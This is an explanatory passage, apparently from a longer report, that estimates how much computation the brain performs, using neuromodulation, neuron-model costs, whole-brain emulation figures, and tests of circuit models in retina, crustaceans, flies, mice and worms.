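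Other evidence also links the learning rate to chemicals other than the one Doya assigned to it. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, 102 people learned from rewards whose probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes changing. Methylphenidate, which raises dopamine and noradrenaline, made people's learning rates differ more between the two conditions. Doya's list is a good guide to what a learner has to control, but each item doesn't seem to have its own chemical in the brain.

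Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, gave acetylcholine and noradrenaline different jobs. They proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, such as the usual error rate of a weather forecast, while noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, such as a sudden sign that the forecasts have stopped working. In the task they modelled, a person sees several coloured arrows, and one colour predicts where a light will appear. Sometimes the relevant colour changes without warning. Let A be the estimated chance that the current cue misleads, and N the doubt that it is still the right cue. The person should assume that the colour has changed if

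N > A ÷ (0.5 + A)

The threshold is 0.02 for a cue that misleads 1 per cent of the time and 0.375 for one that misleads 30 per cent of the time, so a single failure of the less reliable cue is much weaker evidence of a change.

The mathematically ideal solution requires considering every possible cue, which Yu and Dayan regard as too demanding for a brain. Their approximation tracks only one cue, how long it has applied, and the two uncertainties. If they are right, these neuromodulators help the brain avoid a large calculation.

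Several drug experiments fit the theory. Nicotine, which imitates acetylcholine, made animals rely less on a cue, and blocking acetylcholine made them rely on it more. Rats with raised noradrenaline noticed sooner that a maze had switched from spatial to visual cues. A 2016 human study by Louise Marshall and colleagues, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty*, also linked noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes. It linked acetylcholine to deciding whether a surprise is chance or a real change, which is close to the theory but not identical.

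### Dopamine carries more than one number

In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice signal errors relative to different predictions of reward, some more optimistic than others. When the mice received unpredictable amounts of a drink, the same amount could raise the firing of some neurons and lower the firing of others. In early theories, by contrast, all dopamine neurons broadcast a single prediction error.

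This can happen if neurons weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10 with equal probability. A neuron that weighs both equally settles on a prediction of 5. If good surprises count three times as much, the prediction V settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, so V = 7.5. If bad surprises count three times as much, it settles at 2.5. Together, such predictions describe the range of possible rewards as well as the average, which helps an animal that has to avoid a small chance of getting nothing.

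Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in their time horizons. This could let the brain separate the size of a reward from its delay. For a neuron with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 8.1 now and a reward of 10 in two steps both have a value of 8.1. A second neuron with γ = 0.5 would give values of 8.1 and 2.5, so the two neurons together can distinguish the rewards.

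A richer dopamine signal would still take little compute. The human midbrain has roughly half a million dopamine neurons. Even at 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond each, they would need 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

### Learning to learn

Dopamine may also train a network that can then learn without it. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, on a series of simple gambling tasks. In each task, the network chose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of reward, which changed from task to task. Its inputs included its last choice and the resulting reward. An algorithm similar to dopamine-driven learning adjusted the weights slowly over many tasks.

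The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks. It still tried both options and came to favour the better one. Its activity kept a running record of which choices had led to reward, and the trained weights turned that record into the next choice. DeepMind's *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* relates this to the idea that people learn specific examples quickly and general skills slowly. Large language models do something similar when they learn a new task from examples in a prompt, although their training is different.

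Mice provide some evidence that the brain works this way. In 2023, Ryoma Hattori and colleagues trained mice on a task in which the better of two options kept changing. Blocking synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, stopped the mice from improving from one session to the next. Once mice had mastered the task, blocking plasticity there didn't stop them from adapting to each change, but silencing the region's activity impaired their performance.

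If much of people's fast learning works like this, that learning needs no weight changes, and a count of the network's ordinary spikes already includes the computation it takes.

### The computation needed for learning

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for learning each time a spike reaches a synapse. Simple learning rules that depend on the activity of both cells, sometimes with a broadcast signal, need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. A network that learns by gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, needs roughly twice the computation of one that doesn't learn. The top of the range is high enough to cover synapses with hidden variables. Carlsmith regards learning as one of the largest uncertainties in his method, and some of the experts he consulted were open to much higher figures.

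A broadcast signal could exceed this budget if a program had to keep updating every synapse, including those that no spike has reached. Applying the three-factor rule to 10¹⁴ synapses every millisecond, at 3 FLOPs each, would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the synapses share the same M, the program can instead keep one running total of the broadcast and, as with other slow changes, leave each synapse's calculation until its next spike. At 10 FLOPs per spike arrival and a firing rate of 1 Hz, this takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Updating the traces when the receiving cells fire might double that.

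Some of the work can't be delayed. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that setting the trace might require a lot of fast computation, even if the trace takes a long time to have any effect. He still expected the compute for three-factor rules to be within a factor of 10 to 100 of one FLOP per arriving spike.

### Dozens of peptides

Peptides are the best reason to suspect that these budgets are too low. In 2019, Stephen Smith and colleagues analysed gene activity in about 22,000 neurons from mouse cortex. They found that almost every neuron made at least one peptide and had receptors for others, and they identified 37 matching pairs of peptide and receptor. Peptides can also organise whole behaviours. *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) traces the targets of the hormones and peptides that control how a developing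 fruit fly sheds its old skin, and shows that these targets form a network with several layers.

Individual peptide signals are slow and rare. According to Carlsmith, releasing one vesicle of peptide can take several hundred spikes, and the molecules may then drift for minutes and act on cells hundreds of micrometres away. But Marblestone cautioned that the many slow signals could still require a lot of computation if they have enough possible states and interact in complex enough ways.

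A rough calculation shows what it would take. The table assumes 50 peptides, 10 FLOPs per update, 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses.

| What the program updates | FLOP/s |
|---|---:|
| Each peptide's concentration in every 0.1-millimetre cube of brain, ten times a second | 6 × 10¹² |
| Each peptide's effect on every neuron, once a second | 5 × 10¹³ |
| A separate interaction for every pair of peptides in every neuron, once a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
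| Each peptide's effect on every synapse, once a second | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

Peptides would therefore matter to the total only if they interacted in complicated ways inside most neurons or acted separately on individual synapses. The crustacean circuit suggests that there are fewer distinct effects than substances. One of its neurons responds to at least 14 substances, but Marder and Thirumalai report that several peptides act on the same current in the cell, and one can leave another with no further effect. These peptides differ mainly in which neurons have receptors for them.

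Some of the variety may also make circuits more reliable. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* found that moderate doses of several neuromodulators together made the rhythms of different crabs more alike. That function would be overhead, like the molecular machinery that keeps this circuit robust. Nobody has tested whether peptides have the same effect in human cortex.

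### Gates and learned rules in AI

Artificial networks also use signals that control how other parts behave. In 2018, Nicolas Masse and colleagues showed that silencing a different random set of units for each task helped a network learn many tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. The method worked best when they also protected important weights. Silencing units also reduced the computation per task, because the program could skip them.

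More recent language models calculate their gates afresh for every token. Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba reported in 2025 that models improved when a learned gate scaled the output of each attention head, a component that collects information from earlier tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 combines such gates with layers called Gated DeltaNet, which have a small memory that changes while the model runs:

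S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

S is a table of numbers used as memory, k identifies what to look up, and v is the value to store there. The term in brackets is the difference between v and what the memory already predicts. The network calculates α, which sets how much old memory to keep, and β, which sets how strongly to learn.

This resembles a three-factor rule, with β as the broadcast signal. In a head with a 128-by-128 memory, one value of α and one of β control all 16,384 stored numbers. Updating the memory takes about five FLOPs per number, near the low end of Carlsmith's estimate for a synapse. Unlike most neuromodulators, these gates can change completely from one token to the next.

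Designers can also have a computer search for the learning rule. *Meta-SpikePropamine* applies this idea to networks of spiking neurons with eligibility traces. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a rule discovered by computer outperformed the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well in environments that the search had not used. The search improved the rule using data from many agents as they learned with it.

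Such searches can take a lot of compute even when the resulting rule takes little to run. If testing one candidate rule takes a training run of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, testing 10,000 candidates takes 10²² FLOPs, or about four months at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though the winning rule might need only five FLOPs per spike. Evolution's search took hundreds of millions of years, and dopamine's role in carrying a prediction error is only part of what it found.

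## Why does simulating a neuron cost more than doing its job?

Carlsmith estimates that computing when a neuron fires takes between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s. The range is wide because neuroscientists' neuron models vary greatly in detail, and nobody knows how much detail the brain's tasks require.

### Five models of a neuron

The simplest model is the unit in an artificial neural network. It adds its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Like a neuron, the unit combines its inputs nonlinearly, but it does not produce spikes and usually does not model changes over time.

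An integrate-and-fire neuron has a voltage v that changes over time. Every millisecond, a program calculates

new v = v + I + a − bv

where I is the input current and the constants a and b pull the voltage back towards its resting level. If v crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and v resets. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted four operations and one comparison per millisecond. He advised against using the model in most simulations because it can't reproduce some of the most basic behaviour of cortical neurons. For example, most excitatory neurons in the cortex gradually slow down when they receive a steady current, but this model keeps firing at the same rate.

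His own model adds a second variable, u, which stands for slower processes that restrain the voltage:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 millivolts, it resets to c, and u rises by d. With different values of a, b, c and d, the model can reproduce 20 kinds of behaviour of real neurons, including slowing down, firing in bursts and spiking after inhibition ends. It takes 13 operations per millisecond, but it does not represent individual ion channels.

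The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, calculates how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the neuron's voltage changes, and how much current flows through each type. Researchers can measure most of its parameters in real cells. Because the model traces the shape of every spike, it needs time steps of about 0.1 milliseconds. Each step takes 120 operations, so simulating one millisecond takes 1,200.

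All these models treat the neuron as a single point. A many-compartment model divides the cell into up to several hundred pieces, each with its own voltage, and calculates the currents between neighbouring pieces. It keeps the cell's shape but leaves out most of its chemistry.

Carlsmith converted several of these counts into estimates for a brain with 10¹¹ neurons. The table adds the integrate-and-fire model. It covers only the step from a neuron's total input to its output, so the work at synapses is extra.

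| Model | FLOPs per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Detailed many-compartment | about 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁴ |

For example, the Izhikevich model needs 13 FLOPs per millisecond × 1,000 milliseconds per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds these to 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷.

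The last row is much less reliable. Carlsmith scaled it up from the deep network that imitated a layer 5 cell, because that network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it copied. But running time depends on the program and the computer as well as the arithmetic. Counting the arithmetic directly gives a far lower figure, about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, if each cell has 300 compartments and each compartment needs a full set of Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

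Even the hundredfold gap in computation between the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models is doubtful. The Hodgkin–Huxley model needs about nine times as many operations per time step and, in Izhikevich's comparison, ten times as many steps. In later tests, with time steps chosen to make each model accurate, the two needed similar amounts of computation.

The totals also assume that a program updates every neuron at every step. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar instead allowed 1,200 FLOPs each time a neuron fires, which comes to only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain at 0.1 to 1 Hz. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected firing decisions to add almost nothing to the total because there are far fewer neurons than synapses (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, 2019). That would be true with Sarpeshkar's method if each spike arriving at a synapse took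 100 FLOPs, but not if every neuron needed Hodgkin–Huxley equations at every step.

### From groups of neurons to single molecules

In their 2008 report on whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate a human brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith quotes these figures:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---:|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
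| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Concentrations of the chemicals in cells' metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The estimates come from a simple multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of parts × FLOPs per update × updates per second

More detail usually means more parts, and smaller parts often change faster, so the program must also update them more often. The resulting estimates are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't seem to match Sandberg and Bostrom's own method, since 10¹⁵ parts × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 updates is 10¹⁹.

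Every row describes the same brain performing the same tasks. The number rises by 28 orders of magnitude only because the simulation has to reproduce more of what happens inside the brain. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to think the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The numbers for those two levels still differ by a factor of 10 million, and people who attend such a workshop may not be typical of neuroscientists.

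### Predicting a system and doing its work

Predicting a hurricane's path can take a supercomputer, which divides the atmosphere into millions of blocks and repeatedly calculates the wind, temperature and pressure in each. But as Carlsmith's comparison showed, the hurricane couldn't do the supercomputer's work, because the air moves without doing any of that arithmetic.

Simulating a neuron can take much more arithmetic than doing its job, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a cell's only job is to fire when at least five of its inputs are active within 10 milliseconds. A program can do this by counting the active inputs and comparing the total with five. Simulating the cell for those 10 milliseconds with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take 12,000 FLOPs. The simulation would also give the exact shape of the spike, but that detail is useless if the receiving cells respond only to whether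 the neuron fired.

Like the 6502 chip, a pocket calculator takes far more computation to simulate than it performs, and the gap grows with the level of detail. Imagine one with 10,000 transistors and a clock that ticks 100,000 times a second, which takes a tenth of a second to multiply two numbers. A simulation that spent one operation on each transistor at each tick would need

10,000 × 100,000 × 0.1 = 10⁸ operations

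for a multiplication that an ordinary computer can do in one. A more realistic simulation might calculate each transistor's voltage 100 times per tick, using 100 operations each time. It would need 10¹² operations, and the calculator would still have multiplied only two numbers.

A simulation that includes everything relevant to a task sets an upper limit on the computation the task needs, but that limit may be far too high to be useful. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the brain's metabolism is more than 1,000 times the maximum of about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s derived from Landauer's principle, so most of that arithmetic can't correspond to operations in the brain that each erase a bit.

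### Why keep the detail?

The calculator is easy to simplify because everyone knows what it is for. Someone who didn't know might remove the transistors that rarely switched during a few tests. If those transistors handled carrying, the calculator would still get 12 × 3 right but would get 17 × 3 wrong. Brain researchers face the same problem. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that they need to know what a circuit is doing before they can tell which details matter, and for most of the brain they don't know.

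Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, pointed out that common measures of accuracy ignore what a signal means. A model of the visual system could predict nearly all of a neuron's responses and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a nematode worm, thinks that estimates should assume the worst case until researchers know how much they can simplify. He suggests first building a working simulation of a simple nervous system, then removing details to see which ones it needs. Erik De Schutter also favours studying the brain's mechanisms in detail before deciding what to leave out. He argues that many common simplifications are based more on habit than on evidence, and that evolution tends to add complexity for good reasons.

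This is sensible advice for research, but it is less helpful for choosing a number. Someone who included every detail that might matter would have no clear reason to stop at ion channels, or even at proteins. De Schutter's good reasons may also have nothing to do with computation. Pearlmutter thought adding up the brain's mechanisms might give too high an estimate, because some of them only do maintenance, and because computers can use shortcuts that brains can't.

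Carlsmith separates how neuroscientists should work from what they will probably find. He thinks the brain's tasks don't require a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, partly because simpler models have often predicted neurons' behaviour fairly well. Paul Christiano gave him another reason, which is that a computer scientist would find it hard to think of any function for which the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are a better building block than something simpler. Neurons may still do complicated processing, but anyone defending high estimates would need to say what that processing achieves.

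### What have large simulations done?

In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a network of 10¹¹ simple neurons, about as many as in a human brain. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate on 27 processors. Storing the synaptic weights would have required about 10,000 terabytes, so the program regenerated the wiring at every step.

Even a small network can be difficult to simulate in real time. Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, simulated the 77,169 neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 300 million synapses. They used integrate-and-fire neurons and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. On a conventional computer cluster, the simulation ran at best about three times slower than real time. On SpiNNaker, a machine designed for networks of spiking neurons, it ran about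 20 times slower than real time.

At 5 FLOPs per step, updating those neurons in real time would take about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. A single modern processor can manage that, so the delay probably came mostly from moving data. The network had no task to perform. Van Albada and colleagues judged its accuracy by how often the neurons fired and by how irregular and how closely correlated their spikes were.

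In 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex in much more detail on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. According to the Allen Institute, the model has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, as Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025).

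In the 32 seconds it takes to simulate one second, Fugaku can perform at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Divided among the 9 million neurons given in the paper's title, that is about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOPs per neuron for each simulated second. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP/s. The true figure is probably far lower, because programs like this rarely get close to a supercomputer's full speed.

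Even this simulation leaves out a lot. The website for Neulite, the software that ran it, describes the neurons as "perisomatic" models, in which the voltage-sensitive channels are around the cell body and the branches are passive, unlike many real dendrites. Arkhipov said that the model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and very detailed sensory input. The published video shows the cortex at rest, and the researchers did not report that it performed any task.

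The model had no body to control and none of the synaptic weights that a particular mouse had learned, so its lack of behaviour doesn't show that the detail is unnecessary. More computing power wouldn't supply those weights. Arkhipov believes a model of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but he stressed that running it wouldn't make it complete or accurate.

Much simpler simulations can perform tasks when their designers choose the connections for that purpose. Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues presented in 2012, has 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons and can recognise handwritten digits and continue sequences of numbers. At 5 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, updating its neurons takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, less than a ten-millionth of Fugaku's full speed.

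## Which neural circuits have simple models reproduced?

Spaun's designers chose its connections to suit its tasks, so its success doesn't show that evolved circuits are equally simple. To find out, researchers have to model a particular animal circuit and compare the model with the real circuit. They have done this for a handful of circuits, mostly close to the senses or the muscles. Some of the models match well, but researchers use different criteria for a match.

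### What counts as a match?

Most studies test whether a model can predict a neuron's activity. A neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus, so even a perfect model can't predict everything. Suppose the stimulus accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in a cell's response and the rest is noise. The best possible model would then have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with the recorded responses. A model that reaches 0.7 explains only 49 per cent of the total variance, but it explains

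0.7² ÷ 0.8² ≈ 77 per cent

of the variance that any model could predict. If the cell were perfectly reliable, the same correlation would leave half of the predictable variance unexplained.

Studies define reliability in different ways. Some report the correlation between responses to two repeats of the stimulus, which in this example is 0.64. If that correlation were 0.8, the ceiling would be √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and a model with a correlation of 0.7 would explain 61 per cent of the predictable variance. The ceiling can also rise, because some apparent noise reflects the animal's arousal or movements, and a model that receives this information can predict more.

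A model that scores well on one kind of stimulus may do poorly on another, so a harder test is to train it on, say, natural films and then try it on moving dots. Researchers can also connect the model to a body and see whether it behaves like the animal. The most demanding test is to replace living tissue with the model and check that the rest of the nervous system still works.

### The retina

The retina is unusually easy to test. Experimenters can keep it alive in a dish, control the light that reaches it and record from its output neurons, the ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Bipolar cells carry signals from the light-sensitive cells to the ganglion cells, and other neurons adjust those signals along the way.

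Moravec's estimate for the retina didn't come from fitting such recordings. In 1998, he assumed that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million places, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

He multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and got 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The method doesn't measure how well such a program would predict a ganglion cell's spikes.

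Models fitted to recordings do have scores. The standard simple one, called a linear-nonlinear model, adds up weighted light levels and applies a function to the sum:

firing rate = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ)

Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, added a second stage of the same kind. They fitted the model to 40 minutes of responses to random flicker, and it predicted ganglion cells' spikes 53 per cent better than the simple version. The model's hidden units also resembled bipolar cells, although the researchers hadn't fitted it to recordings from those cells.

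In the one-stage model, a slight change in the light level xᵢ changes the firing rate in proportion to wᵢ, so the cell's relative sensitivity to different places is the same for every image. Real ganglion cells behave differently. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* describes cells that can signal a brightening in one image and a dimming in another. A convolutional network trained on other natural images reproduced this effect.

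In 2023, Maheswaranathan and colleagues described a three-layer convolutional network they had trained on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes. Its accuracy approached the limit set by the cells' own variability. It also reproduced responses to artificial patterns that were not in its training data, such as the firing of some ganglion cells when a regular series of flashes stops. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* notes that dissecting a network of this kind helped explain how simpler steps produce that response.

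A model has replaced all the retinal processing that comes before the ganglion cells in a living animal. In 2012, Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath used a linear-nonlinear model to convert images into spike patterns, then used light to impose those patterns on genetically modified ganglion cells in blind mice. The mice tracked moving stripes, which they didn't do when the unprocessed image drove the cells, though tracking stripes demands little of an animal's vision.

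### A stomach rhythm

In one part of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, three groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder investigated how precisely they had to set a model's parameters to reproduce this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons with realistic ion channels, then combined 150 selections of neurons with 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths to make about 20 million circuits. About 450,000 of these, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm with timing in the range measured in lobsters. Some of these successful circuits had very different ion channels and synapses from one another.

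An engineer who wants to reproduce the rhythm can therefore choose from hundreds of thousands of settings, but it is much harder for a neuroscientist to work out one animal's settings from its rhythm. Circuits that match under normal conditions can also differ under stress. In 2012, Lamont Tang and colleagues heated the ganglia of several crabs and found that their rhythms, similar at ordinary temperatures, broke down in different ways above 23°C.

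In 2000, Attila Szűcs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to a circuit of lobster neurons that had lost its normal rhythm. The rhythm returned when the electronic neuron oscillated at the circuit's natural frequency.

### Fly brains

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It doesn't record how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds, so a modeller has to assume those values or find them by training.

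In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 simple neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. The same circuit repeats across the fly's eye, so neurons of one type could share their settings, leaving only 734 numbers to learn. They trained the network by adjusting these numbers until it could estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 models this way and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening was known.

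Training contributed little to that perfect score, since models with the real wiring and random settings also predicted these preferences accurately. Training mattered for predicting which direction of motion a cell prefers, but it didn't always lead to the right answer. For one cell type, the 50 models fell into three groups. In one group the cell preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, in another it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 in the upward group and less than 0.4 per cent higher, at 5.316, in the downward group. A network can therefore perform the task almost equally well with a mechanism that the fly doesn't use.

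In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled the fly's brain without training the model. They gave all 127,400 neurons in a map of the brain the same integrate-and-fire equations and made each connection's weight proportional to its number of synapses. They had to tune only one number, the effect of a single synapse. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. After they shuffled the weights, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. The model also predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, which an experiment then confirmed.

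Shiu and colleagues' model was right on 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could test. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen in which most cell types had no effect on the mouthparts. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 of the 106, compared with 101 for the model. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with one false alarm. It was right on 84 per cent of the other predictions.

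The model's errors have plausible explanations. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so inhibitory neurons have no baseline activity to suppress. Another error involved a cell that seems to depend on peptides, which the model leaves out.

### Mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used a deep network rather than a wiring map. They showed films to awake mice and trained the network to predict neural activity from the film and each mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. They trained the network's shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept this core and fitted only the rest of the network.

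With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the network's predictions reached a median correlation above 0.65, measured as a fraction of the best score a perfect model could reach. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to match this. The network also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli absent from its training. For drifting striped patches, 16 minutes of natural films was enough for a correlation above 0.55.

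The square of each correlation gives the share of predictable variance that the model explains, which is about 42 per cent for a score of 0.65 and about 30 per cent for 0.55. Even the best median for another set of recordings, 0.76, leaves about 42 per cent unexplained. The microscope measured calcium only six or seven times a second, which is too slow to show the timing of individual spikes. The mice only watched, so the model wasn't tested on activity that guides a decision.

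### Giving the wiring a body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly that walked and groomed under the control of a model based on a real fly's connectome. The simulated fly can't form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out. The model controlled the body only through a few neurons that the designers had picked by hand, according to Muñoz Arias in *The cyborg fly* (2026).

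Many more demonstrations appeared in September, after researchers released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose source he could find and concluded that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play a video game had been trained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

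Training can make a simulated animal move realistically even when the connectome contributes little. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained a second network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the simulated body walked very much like a fly. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which also used trial-and-error training to make a fly connectome control a simulated body.

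In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons with the settings from Shiu's model and used two fixed rules to link them to a body, without training any part of the system. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources, while a fly with shuffled connections reached 18 per cent. However, one of the rules calculated the turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network supplied a single number, which set whether the fly turned towards or away from the odour, and how strongly.

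Muñoz Arias rebuilt this experiment and tested the effect of fixing that number at 1. The table shows how many of the 32 odour sources the fly reached on average.

| Network | Network sets the number | Number fixed at 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intact | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled connections | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Main odour-learning cells removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

The real wiring gave no advantage when the number was fixed. When Muñoz Arias disabled the turning rule, even the intact fly found only 1.9 sources, no more than a fly wandering at random. The wiring determined whether the fly liked the odour, while the turning rule controlled how it navigated.

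In further simulations based on one female and one male fly, Muñoz Arias found that the wiring could produce simple responses. Sugar made the mouthparts extend in every run, and the legs resisted a push. But the simulated flies couldn't coordinate six legs or stay upright in the air without engineered controllers. Xu (2026), in *Scientists use a brain atlas to predict a virtual fruit fly's movements*, describes a more detailed body from the Janelia research campus, with motor neurons connected to 96 leg muscles. When its designers prompted this fly to turn, the neurons that adjust its gait showed activity like that in living flies. That model used machine learning, so it doesn't show that wiring alone is enough.

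### A worm with 302 neurons

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. No model yet reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

Some models reproduce parts of the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control crawling and treats more than 100 others as inputs. Once fitted to whole-brain recordings, the model reproduced the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) simulates the worm's nervous system and body together, but settings tuned for one behaviour didn't necessarily work for others.

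The wiring map also leaves out some of the worm's signals. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that signals travelling outside the synapses explained part of the difference.

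Computing power is not the obstacle. Simulating 302 neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into 300 compartments would raise this to about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is within the capacity of a single graphics chip.

Missing parameters are a better explanation, because they would account for 302 worm neurons being harder to model than 45,669 fly neurons. The fly's visual pathways have about 700 neurons of each type, which can share parameters. The worm's neurons belong to 118 types, with fewer than three neurons per type on average, so almost every neuron needs its own parameters. Recording the worm's activity isn't enough to determine them, because many sets of parameters can fit the same recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend disturbing individual neurons to narrow down the possibilities, and note that researchers rarely have both the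 wiring and the activity of the same animal.

When Minnick and colleagues tested fly models without a body, only 7 of 15 known pathways worked as they do in real flies. One escape pathway failed because its last connection is mainly electrical, and the connectome records only chemical synapses. Adding that connection by hand made the pathway work. Each odour also activated 68 per cent of the cells that should represent it sparsely, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in real flies. Reducing one class of synapses to 15 per cent of its assumed strength brought the figure close to the natural range, and neither this change nor the added connection required much more arithmetic.

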